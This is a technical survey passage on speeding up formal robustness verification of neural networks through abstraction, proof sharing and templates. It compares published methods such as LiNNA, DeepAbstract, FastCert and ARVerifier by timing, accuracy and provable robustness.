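The researchers tested the method on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. The table gives the average time to finish an explanation and the average number of pixels still in the explanation when the time limit ran out. The limit was 100 seconds for MNIST, 1,000 for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for GTSRB.

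| Images | Time: original network | Time: with abstraction | Pixels at limit: original network | Pixels at limit: with abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 208 s | 122 s | 409 | 204 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,838 s | 1,181 s | 449 | 308 |
| GTSRB | 23,504 s | 10,235 s | 502 | 231 |

Abstraction reduced the time by 41%, 36% and 56%. Both methods reach the same explanation if given enough time, so the smaller explanations at the time limit are due to faster progress, not a better choice of pixels.

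Trying a very small network first takes little time. On GTSRB, an average query took 1.89 seconds with 10% of the neurons and 15.68 seconds with 90%. On MNIST, the adaptive method, which increases the size only when necessary, also worked better than any fixed size tested. With 10% of the neurons throughout, 507 pixels remained at the time limit because many proofs failed. With 50%, the best fixed size, 286 remained, compared with 204 for the adaptive method. On CIFAR-10, a fixed 90% did almost as well as the adaptive method, with 311 pixels against 308, probably because queries took about 0.9 seconds with either 50% or 90% of the neurons.

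On a network for classifying medical text, the time fell only from 0.71 to 0.66 seconds. The researchers attribute this small gain to the network's few nonlinear activations. On a network that guides a taxiing aircraft, their method took 36 seconds, while an earlier paper reported 8,815 seconds for the same task. The two times come from separate implementations, so abstraction may account for only part of the difference.

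### Reusing proofs instead of networks

A program can also keep the original network and reuse part of an earlier proof. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021) introduced this idea and called it proof sharing. Two input regions may barely overlap, but after a few layers the values from one region may lie entirely inside the range from the other. From that layer on, the proof for the larger range covers both.

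In the running example, the inputs within 0.1 of (0.2, 0.5) form a region that doesn't overlap R, since x1 is at most 0.3 there and at least 0.4 on R. But a is again always 0 on the new region, and b lies in [0, 0.1], which is inside its range of [0, 0.2] on R. The earlier proof that y ≤ 0.3 therefore covers the new region, so the verifier can stop after the hidden layer.

To make matches more likely, the verifier stores a template, a box of neuron values at one layer that is as large as possible while the rest of the proof still succeeds. For y ≤ 0.3 with a = 0, the template could allow b to range from 0 to 0.3. According to *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026), existing tools build a template by using binary search to find the largest radius around an image that they can verify. They then take the resulting box at the chosen layer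 and widen it until the proof would fail. They can also start from several regions in which only part of the image varies, which produces more varied templates and more matches.

For each new query, the tool computes neuron ranges up to the chosen layer and checks whether they fit inside a template. If they don't, it continues through the remaining layers as usual, having wasted only the comparison. By contrast, a failed proof on an abstract network wastes the whole attempt.

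Proof sharing works best when one image leads to many similar queries. For example, an attacker may change all pixels in a 5×5 patch, which has 24·24 = 576 possible positions on an MNIST image. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* reports that up to 95% of proofs matched a template in tests with patches and with geometric changes. As the running example shows, different images could also share a template if they have the same label and their neuron values fit inside the same box.

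This last condition is often hard to meet, even for changes to a single image. A ReLU neuron that is unstable in a query must also be unstable in any template that contains the query. Suppose ten queries each leave 20 neurons of a 200-neuron layer unstable. If these are always the same 20 neurons, a template for all ten queries needs only 20 unstable neurons. If no two queries share an unstable neuron, all 200 must be unstable in the template, and the bounds in later layers will probably be too loose to prove anything.

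Das and colleagues found that the share of queries that matched a template varied widely in tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks with seven layers of 200 neurons, trained in six different ways. When few neurons were stable across all queries, templates were unlikely to save time and sometimes slowed verification down. Their tool, FastCert, first tries a small sample of queries, then decides whether to use templates and at which layers. In tests of robustness to arbitrary changes in a limited number of pixels, FastCert was on average 1.13 times faster than an earlier template method.

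### New versions of a network

Developers often retrain a network or round its weights so that it runs on cheaper hardware. An abstraction or template for the old version isn't automatically sound for the new one, even if the two give nearly the same outputs.

According to Das and colleagues, templates have been effective on quantized networks, whose weights have been rounded. Rounding changes the layers after each template, so the tool has to prove again that the template leads to a good output. But this takes one proof per template instead of one per query, and there are usually at most four templates.

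An abstraction with interval weights can also be reused for a new version of the network. It remains sound if every weight and bias of the new version lies within the interval that the abstraction allows for it. In the running example, merging a and b gives the interval [−1, −0.5] for the weight on x2. If retraining changes b's weight from −0.5 to −0.6, the abstraction still covers it, but it would not cover a change to −0.4. The weight on x1 is exactly 1 in both neurons, so even a change to 1.01 would break the soundness guarantee. An engineer who expects small updates could widen all the intervals slightly when building the abstraction, but this would loosen the bounds.

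Region-specific abstractions need more work because any change in the weights can change the ranges of the deleted neurons. The program has to compute the ranges again and check that the old ranges still contain the new ones.

### When sharing saves time

Suppose that building a shared abstraction takes time C, and each query on it takes t on average. A share f of the queries fails and needs a fallback that takes T. The alternative is a fresh region-specific abstraction for each query, which takes s to build and check. For n queries, sharing takes C + n(t + fT) and the alternative takes ns. Sharing therefore saves time once

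n > C/(s − t − fT),

provided that s − t − fT is positive. If it is zero or negative, sharing never pays, however many queries there are.

Ashok and colleagues' timings illustrate the calculation, with direct checks of the original network taking the place of fresh abstractions. The direct checks took 48 minutes for 200 images, so s is 14.4 seconds. With abstraction the total was 36 minutes, including 13 seconds for clustering and building, so C is 13 seconds and t is 10.7 seconds. Without any fallback, sharing saves 3.7 seconds per image and reduces the total time from the fourth image onward.

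Images whose proofs don't lift need a direct check, so T is also 14.4 seconds. The table adds this time, assuming that building the abstraction always takes 13 seconds.

| Share of neurons removed | Proofs not lifted (f) | Time saved per image | Sharing pays from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.7% | 2.5% | 3.3 s | The fourth image |
| 15.3% | 5% | 2.9 s | The fifth image |
| 18.1% | 68.5% | −5.9 s | Never |
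| 19.4% | 100% | −10.1 s | Never |

Building the abstraction takes 13 seconds, less than 1% of the total time for 200 images, so the failure rate matters much more. When the fallback is a direct check, T equals s, and the condition for saving time becomes f < 1 − t/s. The failure rate must be lower than the share of time that the abstraction saves on each query. For t = 10.7 and s = 14.4 seconds, the limit is about 25%.

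These figures favour sharing in two ways. First, a sound version would also have to bound the differences between neurons over each image's box, which would cancel the saving if it took more than about 3 seconds per image. Second, s is the time for a direct check. If a fresh region-specific abstraction reduced that time from 14.4 seconds to less than 10.7, including building time, it would be faster than the shared one from the first image.

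The average t also has to include failed attempts, which can take far longer than successful ones. Elboher and colleagues' method left 95 robustness queries unsolved, compared with seven on the original network. If all of these ran to the 20-hour limit, they added 95·20/900 = 2.1 hours to the method's average and about 9 minutes to the original network's. A user can avoid most of this extra time by giving the abstract network a short time limit and then switching to the original.

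Das and colleagues give a similar formula for templates. Let L be the number of layers, k the layer with the templates, m the number of templates and ρ the share of queries that match. If creating one template takes as long as λ full checks, and comparing a query with the templates takes a negligible amount of time, templates pay once the number of queries exceeds

λm / (ρ·(L − k)/L).

For example, four templates at layer 3 of a seven-layer network, with λ = 20 and ρ = 0.6, give 80/0.343, or about 233 queries. Das and colleagues write that earlier work typically had a few hundred queries per image, so templates like these would save little. Templates at an earlier layer would save more per match, but fewer queries might match them.

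A user can estimate these quantities before committing to either approach. FastCert does this for templates by testing a few queries first. The same test works for a shared abstraction. Running 20 of the 200 images on both networks would be enough to distinguish a failure rate of 2.5% from one of 68.5%.

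## Judging the result: what the measured comparisons show

An abstract network is worth building if it lets a verifier prove more about the original network, or prove the same things in less time. Many published comparisons instead report quantities that are easier to measure, such as the share of neurons removed or the accuracy on test images. The most direct comparison between sample-based and weights-based abstraction uses accuracy, so it shows how well the abstract networks imitate the original but not how much they help a verifier.

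### Activations compared with weights

Chau and colleagues compared four methods on an MNIST network with five hidden layers of 100 neurons. The methods differ in the information they use and in what replaces a removed neuron:

| Information used | Replaced by one similar neuron | Replaced by a weighted sum of neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Activations on sample images | DeepAbstract | LiNNA |
| Weights | Bisimulation | LiNNA applied to weights |

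The comparisons measured accuracy on images used neither for training nor for building the abstraction, as increasing shares of the neurons were removed. Methods that use activations generally kept more accuracy than those that use weights. On a 3×100 network, LiNNA was more accurate than DeepAbstract at every share removed, and DeepAbstract was more accurate than bisimulation.

On wide networks, with four hidden layers of 400 or more neurons each, LiNNA could remove 80% of the neurons without a significant loss of accuracy, compared with 55% for bisimulation. In a 4×400 network, LiNNA would leave 320 neurons and bisimulation 720. Adding more layers of 100 neurons made LiNNA's abstractions slightly more accurate, while bisimulation's became slightly less accurate and their accuracy varied a lot.

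Chau and colleagues found similar results on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images. On a 3×100 network, bisimulation's accuracy was already falling rapidly with 40% of the network removed, while LiNNA's stayed stable up to 60%. LiNNA could remove about 50% of a 6×50 network but 70% of a 6×200 network, which agrees with DeepAbstract's results on wide MNIST networks. On CIFAR-10, LiNNA again did better than bisimulation, but its accuracy did not stay stable up to 60%. Chau and colleagues suggest that this is due to the size and accuracy of the original networks, since fully connected networks are hard to train on CIFAR-10.

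Bisimulation beat the weight-based version of LiNNA when a small share of neurons was removed. A likely reason is that a weighted sum can match a neuron's incoming weights but not its output after the ReLU. For example, if a removed neuron's incoming weights are exactly −1 times those of a remaining neuron, the coefficient −1 reproduces them perfectly. But when the remaining neuron outputs 1, the removed neuron would have output 0, and its replacement gives −1. Bisimulation avoids this error because it starts by merging neurons with nearly equal weights. Once it runs out of these, it has to merge less similar ones, and LiNNA was more accurate when a large share was removed.

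The experiment may underestimate how well abstraction based on weights can work. Nobody had implemented bisimulation before, so Chau and colleagues wrote their own version, which keeps a random neuron from each group. As described, it compares incoming weights one by one, whereas Prabhakar's definition compares pre-sums, the total weight from each merged group. If one neuron receives weights (1, 3) from a merged pair and another receives (2, 2), they are equivalent under that definition because both sums are 4, but this version treats them as differing by 1. Chau and colleagues also had difficulty finding suitable values for the tolerance δ on some CIFAR-10 networks.

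Accuracy on test digits also favours methods fitted to similar digits. The main reason to build an abstraction from weights is to get a guarantee for every input, which test accuracy does not measure.

A program can also use both weights and activations. For instance, it could choose which neurons to merge by their activations on sample inputs, then set the merged weights by Elboher and colleagues' rule. The samples would affect how tight the upper bound is, but not which inputs it covers. Siddiqui and colleagues published a method in 2024 that combines the two kinds of information.

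### Time needed to build the abstraction

The table gives median building times in seconds for MNIST networks with 100 neurons per hidden layer. Each median covers a range of shares of neurons removed. Chau and colleagues recommend the variance-based version of LiNNA, which is the faster one.

| Hidden layers | Bisimulation | LiNNA, variance-based | LiNNA, greedy | DeepAbstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
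| 3 | 1.07 | 1.48 | 55.70 | 187.03 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 1.81 | 92.21 | 335.73 |
| 5 | 1.38 | 2.21 | 120.41 | 1,142.42 |
| 6 | 1.61 | 2.55 | 166.15 | 756.35 |
| 7 | 1.84 | 3.01 | 229.85 | 2,418.94 |

Bisimulation is the fastest method for the networks in the table, slightly ahead of variance-based LiNNA, but Chau and colleagues' conclusion that it is the fastest does not hold for wide networks. With four hidden layers of 400 neurons, bisimulation took 5.84 seconds and variance-based LiNNA took 2.55. Bisimulation's clustering starts from the distance between every pair of neurons in a layer, and a layer of 400 neurons has 79,800 pairs. Variance-based LiNNA needs only one variance per neuron to choose which neurons to keep.

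DeepAbstract probably takes a long time because it searches for the number of clusters in each layer. When Ashok and colleagues set these numbers in advance in their lifting experiment, they needed only 13 seconds for a network with layers of 300 neurons.

None of these times includes verification. DeepPoly took about 14 seconds to check one image on Ashok and colleagues' 6×300 network, so a difference of one or two seconds in building time hardly matters. The minutes or hours that a search takes matter more, but even a slow search can be worthwhile if its result is used for enough queries.

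### Why retained accuracy is not verified robustness

Accuracy is measured at separate points, while a robustness proof covers every point in a region. Two abstractions of the running example show that accuracy can be a poor guide to provable robustness. Suppose outputs up to 0.3 mean label A and larger outputs mean label B. Over the square of inputs, network 2a gives the same label as the original on about 87% of the area, and 2b on about 90%. Both also give the original's label, A, at (0.5, 0.9).

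Their value for proofs is very different:

- On R, where ε = 0.1, the original always gives label A. The network 2b reaches 0.4, so a verifier working on it can't prove this.
- With ε = 0.2, the original reaches 0.35 at (0.7, 0.7), so it isn't robust. The network 2a outputs 0 throughout this larger box, so a verifier would prove it robust and draw a false conclusion about the original.

Because 2b is an upper bound on the original, the only error it can cause is failing to prove a true property of this form, whereas 2a can lead to a false proof. The accuracy figures, which differ by three percentage points, do not show which kind of error each can cause.

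Tests on unseen images have the same limitation even when they measure individual neurons. The typical errors of LiNNA's replacements stayed small on test images, but Chau and colleagues found that the largest errors, which a proof has to allow for, seemed to grow steadily as they removed more neurons. They suggest that removing more neurons may not make the abstraction fail much more often, but makes its failures worse.

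Chau and colleagues chose accuracy as their measure because they were studying abstraction in general, and they left a comparison of verifiers for later work. A reader who wants to know whether an abstraction helps with robustness checking needs other measures.

A proof about the abstract network counts only if it also holds for the original network. A comparison should report the number of queries proved this way next to the number that the same verifier proves directly on the original network within the same time limit. A percentage alone can mislead. For example, a rate of 100% in Ladner and Althoff's results shows that the reduction lost no proofs, but not how many images CORA could verify without it.

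Total time has to include building the abstraction, failed attempts, refinement, any final check of the original network, and the time spent on queries that reached the time limit. A median over only the queries that both methods solved leaves out those on which abstraction failed.

The share of neurons removed means little without the perturbation radius ε. On the 6×200 ReLU network with a bucket tolerance of 0.005, Ladner and Althoff removed 70.7% of the neurons at ε = 0.001 but only 44.3% at ε = 0.005, without losing a proof in either case.

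MNIST stores each pixel as one of 256 grey levels, which are about 0.004 apart when pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a box with the smaller radius, ε = 0.001, contains no other image that this format can represent. With ε = 0.005 each pixel can move by one level, and with ε = 0.01 by two. A proof at 0.001 can still be useful if the network receives unrounded values, but a large reduction at this radius is weak evidence that the method will work on harder queries.

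### Ladner and Althoff's comparison with DeepAbstract

Ladner and Althoff write that DeepAbstract can make large reductions without formal guarantees, but that 80% to 90% of the neurons remain when guarantees are required. They report that their own method provides sound error bounds and achieves reductions similar to those DeepAbstract makes without guarantees.

That range matches Ashok and colleagues' lifting experiment, where 80.6% to 86.7% of the neurons remained. But none of the proofs could be lifted at the lower end. The guarantees also relied on distances measured only at the samples, so a sound version of DeepAbstract could give different figures.

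The two setups don't match:

| | DeepAbstract's lifting experiment | Ladner and Althoff |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | Six of 300 neurons | Six of 100, 200 or 500 neurons |
| Images | 200 | 100 |
| Verifier | DeepPoly | CORA, using zonotopes |
| Abstract networks | One for all images | A new one for each image |

The last difference matters most because a neuron that is off throughout the box around one digit may be on for another. Ladner and Althoff's method can delete the neuron for the first image and keep it for the second, while a shared network has to represent it for both.

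Ladner and Althoff's claim that their reductions are similar to DeepAbstract's depends on which DeepAbstract results one uses. DeepAbstract removed 30.2% of the neurons from a 6×200 network when accuracy could fall by at most 1%, less than half the 70.7% that Ladner and Althoff removed from a network of the same shape at ε = 0.001. DeepAbstract made much larger reductions when Ashok and colleagues let accuracy fall to about 95%.

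The comparison is still good evidence that bounds for one image allow a much smaller network than one shared by all images. It doesn't show which method is faster over a whole test set. That would require running both methods with the same network, images, radius and verifier, and counting the time for every rebuild and failed proof.

Ladner and Althoff also applied their method to a much larger CIFAR-10 network, with four convolutional layers of up to 32,768 neurons followed by three ordinary layers. They tested radii of 0.01 and 0.001 and found that the radius made less difference to the size of the later layers. They report how many neurons remained but no verification times, so the result shows that the method can shrink a network of this size but not how much time that saves.

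### Whether current verifiers need a smaller network

Elboher and colleagues measured their gains in 2019 against an early version of Marabou. Verifiers have improved greatly since then, and they already use much of the information that region-specific abstraction relies on. On R, for example, DeepPoly's bounds prove y ≤ 0.3 for the original network, so abstraction is unnecessary there.

The best tools in the annual verification competition combine such bounds with branch and bound. Ladner and Althoff note that all the top-ranked tools in 2023 did so, and α,β-CROWN, which also works this way, won in 2026. The competition's scoring is close to the measure a user needs, because it rewards correct answers about the original network within a time limit. Tools get no points just for removing neurons, and a tool that lifted proofs unsoundly would risk the penalty for false proofs.

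The usual reply is that abstraction doesn't have to compete with these tools, because a user can run them on the abstract network. Whether this helps depends on where the verifier spends its time. For a branch-and-bound tool, the total is roughly

number of sub-problems × time per sub-problem.

Removing stable neurons reduces only the time per sub-problem. Replacing unstable neurons with intervals or merging them can also reduce the number of splits. A query with 20 unstable neurons has up to 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations of states. Removing five of these neurons lowers the limit to 2¹⁵ (about 33,000). But the abstraction loosens the bounds, so the verifier may have to split more often on the remaining neurons, or may find a spurious counterexample and have to start again.

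Experiments with exact removal support the reply, since the reduction by Zhong and colleagues made α,β-CROWN 1.52 times faster on average.

The evidence for abstraction with refinement is more recent, and the gains are smaller. *Neuron Similarity-Based Neural Network Verification via Abstraction and Refinement* (2025) tests a tool called ARVerifier in combination with three verifiers on ACAS Xu and MNIST benchmarks. Adding ARVerifier reduced verification time by 11.61% for α,β-CROWN, 18.70% for VeriNet and 12.20% for Marabou.

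ARVerifier also took 26.64% less time than NARv, Liu and colleagues' tool, and 46.87% less than CEGAR-NN, the tool based on Elboher and colleagues' method. Judging by these percentages, the older methods may now be slower than using no abstraction. If the percentages all come from the same queries with Marabou as the verifier, then for every 100 seconds Marabou takes alone, ARVerifier takes 87.8, NARv about 120 and CEGAR-NN about 165. Liu and colleagues had reported that NARv reduced Marabou's time by 86.3%, but that was the best case, not the average. Users therefore can't reliably estimate how much time they would save today from gains measured against older verifiers or on selected queries.

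ACAS Xu and most MNIST networks are small by current standards, and abstraction might help more where direct verification fails, which it still does in many cases. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong et al., 2025) tested a framework called CoVeNN on seven networks with 140 properties in total. CoVeNN verified nearly seven times as many problems as state-of-the-art verifiers, so even if it verified all 140, the other tools verified only about 20.

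CoVeNN divides the work into a sequence of smaller verification problems instead of building one smaller network. It uses assume-guarantee reasoning, in which a proof about one part of a system supplies an assumption for the next. In the running example, one could first prove that a = 0 and b ≤ 0.2 on R, then use only these facts to prove y ≤ 0.3. If an assumption is too loose for the later proof, CoVeNN refines it, much as an abstraction method refines a network that is too coarse. Its results show that current verifiers still need help with some networks, and that other ways of providing this help compete with abstraction.

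Reducing a network's size helps most clearly when the verifier's running time depends heavily on layer width, as Zhong and colleagues found with PRIMA. With α,β-CROWN, their reduction mostly shortened checks that the verifier could already complete.
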